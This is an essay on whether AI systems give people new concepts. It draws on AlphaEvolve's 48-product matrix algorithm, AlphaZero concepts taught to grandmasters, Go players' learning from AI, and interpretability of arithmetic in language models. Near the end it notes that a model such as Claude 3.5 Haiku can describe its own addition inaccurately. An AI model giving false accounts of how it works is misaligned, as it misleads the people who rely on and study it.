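A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers. Multiplying two matrices combines each row of the first with each column of the second. For two-by-two matrices A and B, the top right entry of the product is a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂. Computing all four entries this way takes eight multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. Two of his seven products are a₁₁(b₁₂ − b₂₂) and (a₁₁ + a₁₂)b₂₂, which add up to the top right entry, and each is also used in another entry. As in Karatsuba's method, the entries can themselves be blocks, so a four-by-four product takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications.

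This was still the record for four-by-four matrices in 2022, when DeepMind's AlphaTensor, a program trained by reinforcement learning, found a method that uses 47 multiplications. But that method works only in arithmetic modulo 2 and similar systems, where 1 + 1 = 0. In 2025 Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which uses language models to write programs and an evolutionary search to improve them, found a method that uses 48 and works for complex numbers.

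| Matrices | School method | Record before 2022 | Best known in 2026 | Fewest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 | 8 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 3 × 3 | 27 | 23 | 23 | 21 to 23 for ordinary numbers, 23 modulo 2 |
| 4 × 4 | 64 | 49 | 48, or 47 modulo 2 | not known |

*Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve matched the best known count for 38 of the 54 matrix sizes it was tested on and improved it for 14. The lectures call the 48-product algorithm a historical breakthrough. *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic, 2025) notes that someone had announced a similar result earlier.

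They then improved AlphaEvolve's algorithm by changing the coordinates used to describe the matrices, which removed the complex numbers and left only fractions. A later paper, *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices* (2026), reduced the rounding errors. *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (2026) cut the remaining work to 204 additions, subtractions and scalings. The school method needs 64 multiplications but only 48 additions, so the new algorithm takes more steps in total when the entries are single numbers. It can be faster when the entries are large blocks, because multiplying blocks takes far more computation than adding them.

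None of this explains why 48 products are enough. Written out, the algorithm is a list of lines such as

$$(a_{21}-a_{11}+a_{31}-a_{41})(b_{12}-b_{22}+b_{14}-b_{24})$$

and one form of the fractional version has 960 nonzero coefficients. Anyone can check that the terms cancel correctly, but the check gives no hint of how to find a similar list for another size.

Dumas and colleagues found that the 48 products fall into a group of 16 and a group of 32. A set of 32 symmetries generates each group from a single product, which they call a seed, so two seeds and the symmetries can replace the whole list. This is a gain in understanding, but the theory of these symmetries is much older than AlphaEvolve, and the researchers write that the "structural origins" of such symmetry groups "remain unclear".

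The three-by-three case suggests that many such lists may hold no particular lesson. All the seven-product methods for two-by-two matrices are versions of Strassen's, related by symmetries. *So Many Ways to Multiply 3×3 Matrices* (Perminov, 2026) collects 62,029 methods for three-by-three matrices with 23 products, no two of which are related in this way. The variety has practical value, because some methods need fewer additions than others. But a person who studied one method closely might learn mostly about features the other 62,028 lack.

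The same is true of most of the other records. *Meta Flip Graph meets Serendipitous Product* (2026) used a conventional computer search to improve the counts for 207 sizes. Proving that a count can't be improved is a different kind of work. *The rank of 3x3 matrix multiplication over F2 is 23* (2026) showed that 22 products are not enough modulo 2, which settled a question open since 1976.

### An argument instead of a list

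Mathematicians also study how the work grows for very large matrices. They write ω for the lowest number such that, for any exponent p above it, some method multiplies n-by-n matrices in about n^p steps. The school method shows that ω is at most 3, Strassen's method lowers that bound to 2.807, and the 48-product algorithm lowers it to 2.792. More indirect constructions had already brought the bound down to 2.371339. Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*, lowered it to 2.371177 by finding a better solution to a known optimization problem. AlphaEvolve refined their optimizer.

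Later in 2026, OpenAI released three preprints that lowered the bound to 9/4, or 2.25. Mathematicians then spent much of their effort looking for the idea behind the result. Li (2026), in *Semidirect sums of tensors and the matrix multiplication exponent*, found it in what he calls the untwisting lemma.

The lemma removes an obstacle that Strassen met in 1987. He had a construction that combines two small blocks of products with the same outputs. With blocks of size 3, it takes four multiplications, apart from an error that one can make as small as one likes. It looks like a matrix product that takes six. If it could stand in for that product, ω would be at most

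$$\frac{3\log 4}{\log 6}\approx 2.321$$

But the index that labels the shared outputs is a row number in one block and a column number in the other, so the blocks don't fit together into a single matrix. Strassen's workaround lost part of the saving and gave a bound of only 2.479. The untwisting lemma shows that the blocks can be made to fit when the construction is multiplied by itself many times, with an overhead that becomes negligible. Li applied the lemma to Strassen's construction and improved the bound from 2.479 to 2.322 in one step. That alone would have beaten every bound known before the OpenAI preprints, and Strassen's construction had been available for 39 years.

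Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam (2026), in *Multiplying matrices via polynomials*, describe the proof differently, with products of polynomials as its basic objects. Interpolation makes it possible to multiply two polynomials with a and b coefficients using only a + b − 1 multiplications, which gives Karatsuba's three when each has two coefficients. They extend the bound to every number system in which one can divide, and prove that no combination of the same ingredients can get below 9/4. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026) gives an explicit construction of algorithms this fast. According to that paper, OpenAI's argument proved that such algorithms exist but did not construct them.

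AlphaEvolve had produced an algorithm with no explanation, whereas OpenAI's proof included an explanation but didn't write out an algorithm. The mathematicians credit the proof to OpenAI without saying how much of it came from a model and how much from the company's staff. But the proof did give people an idea they could use on something else.

### Which parts can leave the method

The methods that gave people new concepts all have a part that is useful on its own. Zero outlasted the column arithmetic of its time, logarithms outlasted logarithm tables, and interpolation connects Karatsuba's trick to a bound on matrices. So a reasonable criterion is that a method yields a concept when people can use part of it on a different problem. This is close to the idea behind Evans's generality constraint, that someone who has a concept can apply it to more than one thing.

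The criterion needs two qualifications. First, using the whole method inside a larger program doesn't count. Engineers could build the 48-product algorithm into software that solves equations or draws graphics, but it would still only be multiplying matrices. Second, the concept is new only if the part is new, which rules out prosthaphaeresis.

The carry is a harder case. A pupil who knows only column addition can explain what a carry is, notice when someone has forgotten one and predict that 27 + 15 will need one. By any ordinary standard the pupil has the concept, but uses it only for column addition. Carries also occur when adding times, as when 50 minutes and 20 minutes make an hour and 10 minutes, but the pupil had the concept before learning to add times and would still have it if every clock were decimal.

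Detachability is therefore better understood as evidence that something is a concept, not as what makes it one. If part of a method solves a problem the method wasn't designed for, people have almost certainly gained more than a procedure. If nobody has found such a use, people may still have gained a concept with a narrow range, or they may not have looked long enough.

Strassen's algorithm shows how long this can take. In 1969 it too was a short list of products that happened to cancel correctly. Mathematicians later worked out how to construct it from its symmetries, and Dumas and colleagues report that the same approach gives a method for every larger size, with n³ − n + 1 multiplications for n-by-n matrices. That gives Strassen's seven for n = 2 and 25 for n = 3. Although 25 is worse than the record of 23, the same explanation of why the method works applies to every size. The two seeds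 of the 48-product algorithm could be useful in the same way once somebody explains where their symmetries come from.

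## How does a chess concept that grandmasters lacked differ?

The 48-product algorithm gives the same matrices as the school method, but chess has no equivalent of the school method, because nobody can work out the best move in most positions. A program that plays better than people must choose different moves from theirs.

AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, without human games. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025; preprint 2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched AlphaZero's internal activity for concepts that strong players lack and tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

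Like Ayonrinde and Jaburi, Schut and colleagues treat what people have (H) and what machines have (M) as overlapping sets, but their sets include knowledge and abilities as well as concepts. They looked for M−H, the part that only machines have. It includes new ways of reasoning with familiar ideas, but not sheer computing power.

*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) reports that probes could recover many human chess concepts from the network. A program that teaches itself can therefore learn much of what people already know, so researchers looking for concepts that grandmasters lacked need a way to filter out the familiar ones.

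### Concepts from rejected plans

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search. For each position, the network gives every legal move a probability and estimates who will win. The search uses these estimates to explore possible continuations and produces one preferred line of play and many rejected ones. Schut and colleagues assumed that a concept might explain the difference between the preferred line and the rejected ones.

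They represent a concept as a vector v, which assigns a weight to each entry in the network's activity at one layer. Multiplying the entries by their weights and adding up the results gives a score for any position. If z⁺ is the activity along the preferred line and z⁻ the activity along a rejected one, the method solves

$$\min\|v\|_1\quad\text{such that}\quad v\cdot z_t^{+}\ \ge\ v\cdot z_t^{-}\quad\text{for all } t\le T$$

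where t counts the moves. The preferred line must score at least as high as the rejected one at every step, and the weights must be as small as possible in total, which leaves most of them at zero. (A vector of zeros would satisfy the formula as written, so a usable version has to demand some minimum difference.) Suppose the activity had only two entries, with values 3 and 1 on the preferred line and 1 and 2 on the rejected line. A weight of 1 on the first entry and 0 on the second would separate the lines, with scores of 3 and 1.

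The inequality is reversed for plans that prevent something, such as the loss of a piece. Many vectors fit a single pair of lines, so Schut and colleagues added rejected lines that branch off later. They then looked for other positions, which they call prototypes of the concept, where the same vector separates the preferred line from a rejected one.

The search for advanced concepts focused on positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The versions were 75 points apart on the Elo scale, the standard measure of playing strength. With that gap, the stronger side scores about 61% of the available points.

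### Two filters

The first filter tests whether another program can learn the concept. The student is an earlier version of AlphaZero that picks the same move as the finished version in fewer than a fifth of the test positions. Schut and colleagues trained it to imitate the finished version on some prototypes and tested it on others. For comparison, they trained students on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

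The filter removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts. In the paper's examples, students learned a concept much faster from its prototypes than from random positions. Fifty passes through a small set of prototypes brought them to a level that self-play would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 training steps to reach. But these students also did better on random positions than students trained on random positions. The prototypes may be good training material in general, so some of the improvement probably had little to do with the particular concept.

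The second filter tests for novelty. Schut and colleagues ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through the network. For each set they computed a basis, a list of directions from which one can rebuild the activity. Then they tried to rebuild each concept vector from the first k directions on each list:

$$\text{novelty}=\text{error with human directions}-\text{error with AlphaZero's directions}$$

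They kept a concept only if this was positive for every k they tried. This filter removed another 27.1%, so about 17 of every 1,000 candidates would pass both filters.

In one late layer, the activity from AlphaZero's games spans 8,269 dimensions, while the activity from human games spans 7,857. The positions don't explain this difference, since at the input AlphaZero's span slightly fewer dimensions than the human ones.

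Still, the filter compares positions that occur in games, and players may understand a plan they rarely get to use because their opponents avoid it. The concept vectors also come from AlphaZero's own games, so AlphaZero's directions should fit these vectors a little better even when the concept is familiar. Schut and colleagues concede that judging novelty is partly subjective and that a new concept may be closely related to known ones. Asking strong players to find the moves is a more direct test.

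### A bishop move and a queen sacrifice

One puzzle shows the ninth move of a game. The grandmaster moves White's bishop to e3, a natural square that helps control the centre. AlphaZero moves it to g5, where Black can attack it by pushing a pawn to h6. The bishop then retreats to e3. This gives the grandmaster's position, again with Black to move, except that Black's pawn is now on h6.

The pawn becomes important four moves later, when White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop. A queen is usually worth 9 points and the other two pieces 6 together, so players learn to avoid this trade unless it wins something at once, which it doesn't here. White continues to develop pieces, but the pawn's advance has left Black's king vulnerable. According to Schut and colleagues, White is better with the pawn on h6 but would be lost without it.

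Provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen are familiar ideas. The unusual part is giving up the queen for a long-term advantage, and preparing the sacrifice with a bishop move that seems to achieve nothing. In another puzzle for the same concept, White's plan includes sacrificing a pawn near White's king, which the grandmaster called "not natural".

Schut and colleagues admit it isn't clear exactly what the two puzzles have in common. They compared the concept with others that people had already labelled and found connections to controlling space and recapturing pieces. Those connections give some idea of the concept, but not enough for anyone to recognize a new example.

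### Testing four grandmasters

The four grandmasters, who included former and current world champions, were among the top 0.004% of internationally ranked players. Each worked on three or four concepts, with no overlap between players. In phase 1 they solved four puzzles per concept. In phase 2 they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations. In phase 3 they solved new puzzles for the same concepts, usually four for each. Nobody told them which concept a puzzle illustrated or described the concepts in words.

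A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Phase 1 | Phase 3 | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

The paper gives the last change as 6 points, but the scores it reports are 9 points apart. Together the players solved 25% of the puzzles in phase 1 and 47% in phase 3. They improved on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. On the concept with the bishop move, the grandmaster solved none of four puzzles in phase 1 and two of four in phase 3.

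The grandmasters' comments fit the scores. They called the ideas "clever" and "something new", and found the positions very complicated. After seeing AlphaZero's solution, one said the idea was hard to spot.

Schut and colleagues describe the study as a proof of concept because the sample is small. They report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would make chance a very unlikely explanation. But the other published figures are inconsistent with such a small error. If eight concepts went up, two went down and the total gain was 11 puzzles, the ordinary standard error across concepts is at least 0.3. At best, the average gain is still more than twice the standard error, so it may well be real, but the evidence is much weaker than the paper suggests. If we count only whether each concept went up or down, ten coin tosses would give a split at least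 as uneven about one time in nine.

The study also had no control group. The obvious move was usually wrong in the first twelve puzzles, so a player might look for less obvious moves in the next twelve without having learned any particular concept. Schut and colleagues mention this possibility but think it less likely with players who routinely look for such moves. They could have tested it by showing players the solutions for one concept and then giving them puzzles for another. They made a similar comparison with the student programs by training some on random positions.

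The choice of puzzles adds more uncertainty. Schut and colleagues divided them at random between phases 1 and 3, but with only four puzzles in each phase, one set could easily be harder than the other. A player who got the harder set first would tend to do better on the second, which might partly explain why the player with the lowest score in phase 1 improved the most.

The study therefore gives fairly good evidence that AlphaZero's moves in these positions were unfamiliar to some of the world's best players, and weaker evidence that the players learned the concepts behind them. Freiesleben's definition of a human concept also requires that people be able to explain it to others, and even the players who learned these concepts may not be able to do that.

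### The same filters applied to addition

Schut and colleagues didn't apply their filters to arithmetic, but we can imagine doing so. The teacher would be a network that adds modulo 113 without mistakes, and the student would be a person who can add and find remainders. They would agree on all 12,769 sums before any teaching. The first filter requires a student who disagrees with the teacher most of the time, so it would have nothing to measure.

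We could choose a worse student, such as an early version of the network that has only memorized its training sums. Examples of correct sums might teach it to add, but its score would be the same whether it had learned a Clock, a Pizza or some other method.

The second filter fails for a different reason. A chess player's moves determine which positions come up next, so AlphaZero's games contain positions that human games don't. The way someone adds 55 and 71 has no effect on which sum comes next. People and the network can do all the same sums modulo 113, so running a list of each one's sums through the network would give identical sets of directions. Every concept would then get a novelty score of zero, even one that no person could understand.

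GPT-J's answers differ from people's on about a fifth of sums, because GPT-J gets those sums wrong. Someone who learned to give GPT-J's answers to them would only get worse at addition. When GPT-J and a person both answer correctly, they differ only in how they compute the answer.

### When nobody knows the answer

Chess also has a function, which pairs each position with its best move. The rules of the game determine this function, but people can compute it only for simple positions and have to approximate it elsewhere. When the grandmaster moved the bishop to e3 and AlphaZero moved it to g5, they were using different approximations. Moving the bishop to g5 in that position was new to the grandmaster, and so was the plan behind it. With the Clock, people could already compute every answer, and only the method was new.

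Go players have had the same experience on a larger scale. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* (2019) quotes Ke Jie, then the world's top player, after he lost 3–0 to a version of AlphaGo in 2017. Ke said that people had spent thousands of years improving their tactics, and computers were telling them they were "completely wrong". Learning about the Clock gives no one a reason to say the same of column addition.

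AlphaZero's choice of a move is strong evidence that the move is good, but it isn't proof. Even a program that beats the best humans can be improved on. The version of AlphaGo that beat Ke lost 89–11 to its successor, AlphaGo Zero, a few months later. A grandmaster who gave a different answer from AlphaZero's in the study might occasionally have found a move that was just as good.

One could object that a chess concept is only a faster way to compute a known function. Chess is finite, so a computer with unlimited time could follow every continuation to the end of the game and find the best move without any concept of space or king safety. On this view, AlphaZero's concepts save work in the same way as Karatsuba's three products.

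In principle this is right, but a complete search of chess is far beyond any computer, while a child can check one of the Clock's sums in a minute. People who can't do the search can use a good concept to find answers they would not otherwise have. There is also some evidence that the concepts are more than long calculations. In the first filter, the student program picks its moves with the network alone, so what it learns has to work without looking ahead. The evidence from the grandmasters is less clear, since they had time to calculate.

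The contrast depends on what people can already work out, so it doesn't always separate chess from arithmetic. Any club player can win with a king and rook against a lone king, so a program that did this in a strange way would offer a new method for a familiar result, as the Clock does. But a faster way to multiply can give people products of enormous numbers that they could never have calculated with the school method.

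### What changed in Go

Researchers have much more data on Go players than on the four grandmasters. In 2016, AlphaGo beat the world champion Lee Sedol with moves that surprised experts. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* (2022) reports that AlphaGo estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a person would play its famous move 37. Schut and colleagues use the same move as their main example of knowledge that only a machine had.

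Human play improved soon afterwards. *Computers and chess masters*, a review of research on AI and elite players, describes a study by Choi and colleagues in which the quality of players' decisions was fairly stable until a free deep-learning program came out in early 2017. Quality then rose by more than half a percentage point within a year, and the gain levelled off at two points in less than two years. Younger players improved considerably more than older ones.

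A comparison of Go players gives better evidence than the timing alone that the program was responsible. According to the review, Shin and colleagues found that players in the Korean Army, who had no access to such programs, did not improve significantly, while players with access did.

In a separate 2023 paper, Shin and colleagues examined whether players were also trying new moves. They found that after superhuman programs arrived, greater novelty was associated with better decisions. They suggest that the programs prompted players to abandon traditional strategies and explore, which may have improved their play.

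However, players can adopt a better move without understanding it, or drop a move on someone else's word. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) describes an opening move that had become popular by the early 1990s and had a respectable record. In 1996 the famous player Go Seigen called it poor, and it soon vanished from professional games. It is hard to tell from game records whether players have learned a concept or are deferring in this way. The grandmaster study is far smaller, but it tested players on positions whose solutions they hadn't seen, where copying a move from memory wouldn't help.

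Beheim's own results also suggest a smaller effect. He analysed 118,348 games between people from 1600 to 2024 and found that AI caused only a "modest, short-lived disruption" in opening moves. Players had introduced many new openings in the early 20th century without computers. These results don't contradict Shin and colleagues, because Beheim's measures concentrate on the first two moves, where an idea like move 37 wouldn't show up.

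People may also have been able to find some of the machines' knowledge on their own. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* cites a comparison of human games from the past 300 years with the choices of a program similar to AlphaGo Zero. Agreement between the two had been growing long before such programs existed, and it rose steeply from 2017. People seem to have been moving slowly towards the programs' style of play already, and the programs sped this up.

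Evidence of this kind is still scarce outside games. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (2026) cites the research on Go and the grandmaster study, but describes games as a rare case where strategies discovered by machines have shaped how people solve problems.

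## What would be worth teaching, and to whom?

The grandmasters had an obvious reason to study AlphaZero's plans, because better moves win games. People can already get the right answer to 27 + 48, so an unfamiliar way of adding would have to offer some other benefit to be worth teaching, and that benefit depends on who is learning.

A method's novelty is a poor guide to whether it is worth teaching. Adding 1,000,003 to both numbers and subtracting 2,000,006 from the total may be a new method, but nobody would gain anything from learning it. Checking a sum by its remainder after division by 9 is about a thousand years old and still catches mistakes. Ayonrinde and Jaburi make a similar point about explanations of neural networks, arguing that the best one depends on a person's existing concepts and purpose. That purpose might be to make a crude change to a model, guarantee its performance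 or satisfy curiosity.

### A person doing sums

Suppose someone adds 27 and 48 by residues, with moduli 7, 9 and 11. No two of these share a factor, so the three residues together identify any whole number below 7 × 9 × 11 = 693.

| Modulus | Residue of 27 | Residue of 48 | Residue of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 6 | 6 | 12, which wraps to 5 |
| 9 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 11 | 5 | 4 | 9 |

To turn 5, 3 and 9 back into an ordinary number, the person needs three helper numbers. The first, 99, leaves remainder 1 when divided by 7 and is a multiple of 9 and 11. The other two, 154 and 441, do the same job for 9 and 11. The person multiplies each residue by its helper and adds up the results:

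$$5\times 99+3\times 154+9\times 441=495+462+3969=4926$$

Dividing 4,926 by 693 leaves the remainder 75, which is the answer.

That took sixteen steps: six divisions to find the residues, three additions, one wrap, three multiplications, two more additions and a final division. Column addition takes three (7 + 8, 2 + 4 and the carry). One of the sixteen steps adds 3,969 to 957, so anyone who can finish the residue method can already do a harder sum than the one they started with. Counting up in elevens from 9 until the other remainders fit avoids the multiplications but requires testing seven candidates.

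Parts of the method are useful, though. A number and the sum of its digits leave the same remainder when divided by 9, so that row of the table takes almost no work. The digits of 48 add up to 12, which leaves 3, and the digits of 27 add up to 9, which leaves 0. The answer should therefore leave 3 + 0 = 3, and 75 does. If the person had forgotten the carry and written 65, the remainder would be 2. This check, called casting out nines, misses swapped digits, since 57 and 75 have the same digit sum, but a similar check with 11 catches a swap of two neighbouring digits.

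Residues are also useful in hardware. In ordinary addition, a carry may have to travel from the last column to the first. Residues pass no carries to each other, so three small circuits can work at the same time. Engineers have designed residue arithmetic for computers since the 1950s, and they use it in signal processing and cryptography, where faster addition and multiplication over a long series of steps can make up for the extra work of converting the numbers. It is poorly suited to other jobs, such as finding the larger of two numbers. The residues of 100 are 2, 1 and 1, all smaller than the corresponding residues of 75, which are 5, 3 and 9.

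People worked all of this out without neural networks. A Chinese textbook from roughly the fourth century includes the problem of finding a number from its remainders after division by 3, 5 and 7. Someone who first heard of residues through research on transformers would still learn something useful, but they could have learned it from existing books.

### People who build models

Engineers can pass a mechanism on to a model by building it in. *FoNE*, by Zhou, Fu and colleagues, does this with the Fourier features that researchers had found inside language models. The aim was to fix two problems: a model's vector for a number mainly reflects how often the number occurs in text, and many models split long numbers into several tokens that they must then recombine.

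FoNE, short for Fourier Number Embedding, represents every number as a single token and uses two coordinates for each digit. Each pair of coordinates gives a position on a circle, so 375 needs three circles. If the periods are 10, 100 and 1,000, 375 sits at 180 degrees on the first circle, 270 on the second and 135 on the third. A formula gives these positions, so the model doesn't have to learn them from examples.

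On six-digit addition, a model with FoNE reached 99% accuracy with 64 times less training data than models that split numbers into digits or larger pieces. It used a sixth as many tokens per number as the digit-based models and a third as many as the models that used larger pieces. A transformer with 38 million weights, trained from scratch with FoNE, did better at addition, subtraction and multiplication than a Llama model with about a billion weights that was given extra training. FoNE was the only method Zhou and colleagues tested that correctly solved every problem in a test set of more than 100,000.

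These large gains give engineers the clearest practical reason of any learners to know about the circles. But FoNE differs from split numbers in two ways, because it uses circles and also puts the whole number in one token. Comparing it with a single token that lists the ordinary digits, which would contain the same information, would show how much the circles contribute. FoNE also supplies only the representation, so the network still has to find its own way of combining two numbers, a step nobody has fully explained in GPT-J.

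The idea was also partly familiar to engineers, because the original transformer of 2017 used sines and cosines to mark each word's position in a text. The research on arithmetic gave them a reason to try sines and cosines on the numbers themselves.

### People who design algorithms

A mechanism found in a network can also help someone write a better program by hand. The best example comes from Boolean satisfiability, or SAT, the problem of choosing true or false for each of many variables so that every condition in a list holds. Each condition is called a clause, and a typical one is "x is true, or y is false, or z is false".

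WalkSAT, a classic program from the 1990s, starts by randomly setting each variable to true or false. It then picks a clause that doesn't hold, flips one of the variables in it, and repeats this until every clause holds or it runs out of time.

NeuroSAT is a neural network for the same problem. Its designers trained it on millions of random formulas with 10 to 40 variables, each labelled only by whether it had a solution. In *Concept Learning in the Wild*, Shoham, Cohen and colleagues (2024) ran it on formulas with up to 2,000 variables and found that two directions accounted for about 98% of the variation in its activity.

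The first direction closely tracked support. A variable supports a clause if it is the only one that makes the clause hold. If x, y and z are all true, the clause above holds only because of x, so flipping x would break it. Flipping a variable that supports no clauses breaks nothing. When NeuroSAT failed to find a solution, its activity matched the true support less closely. This correlation is evidence that the network uses support, but it is weaker evidence than the patching experiments on GPT-J.

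Shoham and colleagues then counted how often NeuroSAT flipped variables with different amounts of support, and wrote a similar rule into WalkSAT. Two thirds of the time, the new program flips a variable that supports no clauses and appears in a clause that doesn't hold. The rest of the time, it flips a variable that supports one clause. The new program reached a solution about 1.5 times as fast as the original WalkSAT. The published comparison averages results from 40 random formulas of one size and difficulty, so the gain might differ on other formulas.

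SAT researchers had used support long before NeuroSAT. An existing variant, WalkSAT++, already flips variables without support whenever it can. In the comparison it was faster than the original but slower than the new program, so some of the improvement was available without a neural network. The idea of also flipping variables with a little support fairly often came from NeuroSAT. NeuroSAT itself reached a solution faster than any of the three programs, but the comparison didn't include the best modern solvers.

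Still, this is a modest practical gain from a concept that people already had. Support also passes the test of being useful outside the method where someone found it, since WalkSAT can use it without a neural network.

Shoham and colleagues also tried to teach the concepts to a simpler student network with 91% fewer weights. It couldn't learn from the information that NeuroSAT had received, but it could learn by imitating a compressed version of NeuroSAT's activity. They write that the student performs as well as NeuroSAT, but in their detailed results it does worse on random formulas. It solved 16% of the hardest ones, while NeuroSAT solved 43%. The student did solve nearly all of the formulas constructed to have a solution.

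### People who have to predict mistakes

Anyone who relies on a model's sums would like to know how they go wrong, and the account of GPT-J's circles is some help. When GPT-J gets a sum wrong, its answer is ten too low or ten too high 73.6% of the time.

A single guess is less reliable. Answers ten too low and ten too high look the same on the circles, so choosing between them at random would succeed about 37% of the time. Always choosing the lower number would raise this to 45.7%, but the reason to do so comes from a tally of GPT-J's errors, not from the circles.

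The pattern also affects which check to use on GPT-J's sums. An answer that is wrong by ten has the correct last digit, so someone who checks only that digit will miss the error. Casting out nines catches every such error, because 10 leaves remainder 1 when divided by 9.

But the circles don't explain why GPT-J gets some sums wrong and others right. For example, they give no reason to expect more errors on 27 + 48 than on 31 + 15. Someone checking the model's answers doesn't need the theory either, because a list of a few hundred mistakes would reveal that some are off by ten. Accounts based on heuristics or decimal digits also predict these errors.

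Wen and colleagues' account of carries in Qwen3-4B does better at predicting which sums will fail. In 149 + 248 + 102, the tens digits add up to 8 and the units digits to 19, which together contribute 0.8 + 0.19 = 0.99 hundreds. The correct carry is 0 and the answer is 499. But an error of 0.05, typical in their model of the noise, could push 0.99 past 1 and turn the first digit into a 5. In 123 + 392 + 136, where the corresponding figure is 1.51, the same error would do no harm. Someone who knows this can mark the risky digit before seeing the model's answer. (Wen and colleagues tested the idea on much longer numbers.)

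The two accounts describe different models, and someone who applied the lessons of one to the other would check the wrong things. Carries seem to cause most of Qwen's errors, but a carry makes no significant difference to whether GPT-J's answer is ten too low. Anyone with a calculator is also better off using it than learning to predict a model's mistakes. These predictions are most useful to researchers checking whether they have understood a model.

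### Students of mathematics

For a mathematics student, the Clock could be a concrete way into Fourier analysis on finite groups. University courses often start this subject with a definition whose purpose isn't obvious. For addition modulo n, the basic functions are

$$\chi_k(a)=\cos\frac{2\pi ka}{n}+i\,\sin\frac{2\pi ka}{n}$$

where i is the square root of −1. This is simply the place of the number a on the circle with frequency k, written as one complex number. The functions matter because

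$$\chi_k(a+b)=\chi_k(a)\,\chi_k(b)$$

so multiplying two of these complex numbers adds their angles. That one line contains both of the trigonometric identities behind the Clock.

A student can see the rest with a modulus as small as 5. The sum 3 + 4 is 7, which wraps to 2. There are only two different circles, with frequencies 1 and 2. The table gives the scores of the right answer, the two answers one step away (1 and 3) and the two answers two steps away (0 and 4).

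| Part of the score | Right answer | One step away | Two steps away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | 1 | 0.309 | −0.809 |
| Frequency 2 | 1 | −0.809 | 0.309 |
| Constant | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Total | 2.5 | 0 | 0 |

With both circles and the constant, the score for every wrong answer cancels to exactly zero. The same happens for a modulus of 113 with all 56 circles. The network that Nanda and colleagues examined used only five, so its wrong answers don't score exactly zero, but they score well below the right one. A student who has followed the small table can ask sensible questions about the large network, such as how many circles it could lose before it made mistakes.

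The next idea comes from shuffling a deck of cards, where the order of the shuffles matters. Single complex numbers can't represent shuffles faithfully because their product is the same in either order, but matrices can because their product can depend on the order. This example is a good way to motivate representation theory, which describes groups using matrices and which many students first meet without knowing what problem it solves.

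All of this mathematics is older than neural networks, so the network offers only an example of it. Shoham and colleagues doubt even that, saying that Nanda and colleagues' analysis gives a clear account of cause and effect but that it is still hard to get an explanation from it that people can understand. How hard depends on the audience, since someone who remembers cosines can check the table above in a few minutes. To find out whether the example works better for teaching the subject than, say, the analysis of musical notes, a teacher would have to try both.

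### How to tell whether someone has learned it

Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Generated Explanations Do Not Suffice for Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, use a standard that requires a learning system to improve its own performance and also teach people what it has learned, so that their performance measurably improves. They conclude that explanations written by language models are not enough to meet this standard. No explanation of the Clock could meet it for addition, because people who can already add could only improve their speed, and the Clock would make them slower.

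*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* offers a test in which the learner predicts whether one of the model's concepts applies to new examples. This test doesn't require the learner's performance to improve. If researchers can't determine the right answers, they measure performance instead, for instance by checking whether a chess player's rating goes up.

The prediction test can easily go wrong with arithmetic. Just by adding correctly, someone who has never heard of a helix can predict GPT-J's answers 80.5% of the time, Llama's 98% of the time, and those of a small network that adds perfectly 100% of the time. A high score would therefore show only that the learner can add. To test what a person knows about the mechanism, researchers have to ask about cases where that knowledge changes the prediction.

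One such case is a damaged network. Suppose a researcher removes all the circles except the one with frequency 1 from a network that adds modulo 113, and asks how this will affect 35 + 91 compared with 55 + 71. Being good at addition doesn't help answer this question. A learner who understands the Pizza will expect the damage to be much worse for 35 + 91, because 35 and 91 lie almost opposite each other on that circle, while a learner who understands the Clock will expect no such difference.

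The same paper proposes that language models do the teaching. In what it calls agentic interpretability, the model holds a long conversation with a person, tracks what the person understands, and adjusts its explanations accordingly. A chess model might detect that a player understands sacrifices but not slow positional play, and choose puzzles to match. The examples are hypothetical. The approach is also hard to evaluate, because each answer changes what the model teaches next and so every learner gets a different lesson.

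A bigger problem is that the model may be unable to describe accurately how it works. The paper acknowledges this, and Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of carrying the 1 is an example. Someone could come away from a conversation with such a model understanding column addition very well but believing something false about how the model adds. The paper suggests that researchers could change the model's internal activity during the conversation and check whether its explanations still fit. That check seems essential for arithmetic.

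Teaching also requires words, and Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that people should coin new words for machine concepts, because familiar words suggest that a model means what a person would mean by them. A good new word is broad enough to use often but narrow enough to be informative. It should also name something the learner can't yet understand alone but could with help, an idea Hewitt and his colleagues take from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky.

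"Clock" and "Pizza" are already words of this kind, and each replaces a page of trigonometry. "Circular addition" would be too broad to distinguish them, and a list of the network's weights would be too detailed to apply to any other network. A student who knows some trigonometry could learn both concepts, though a child who has just learned to count could not.

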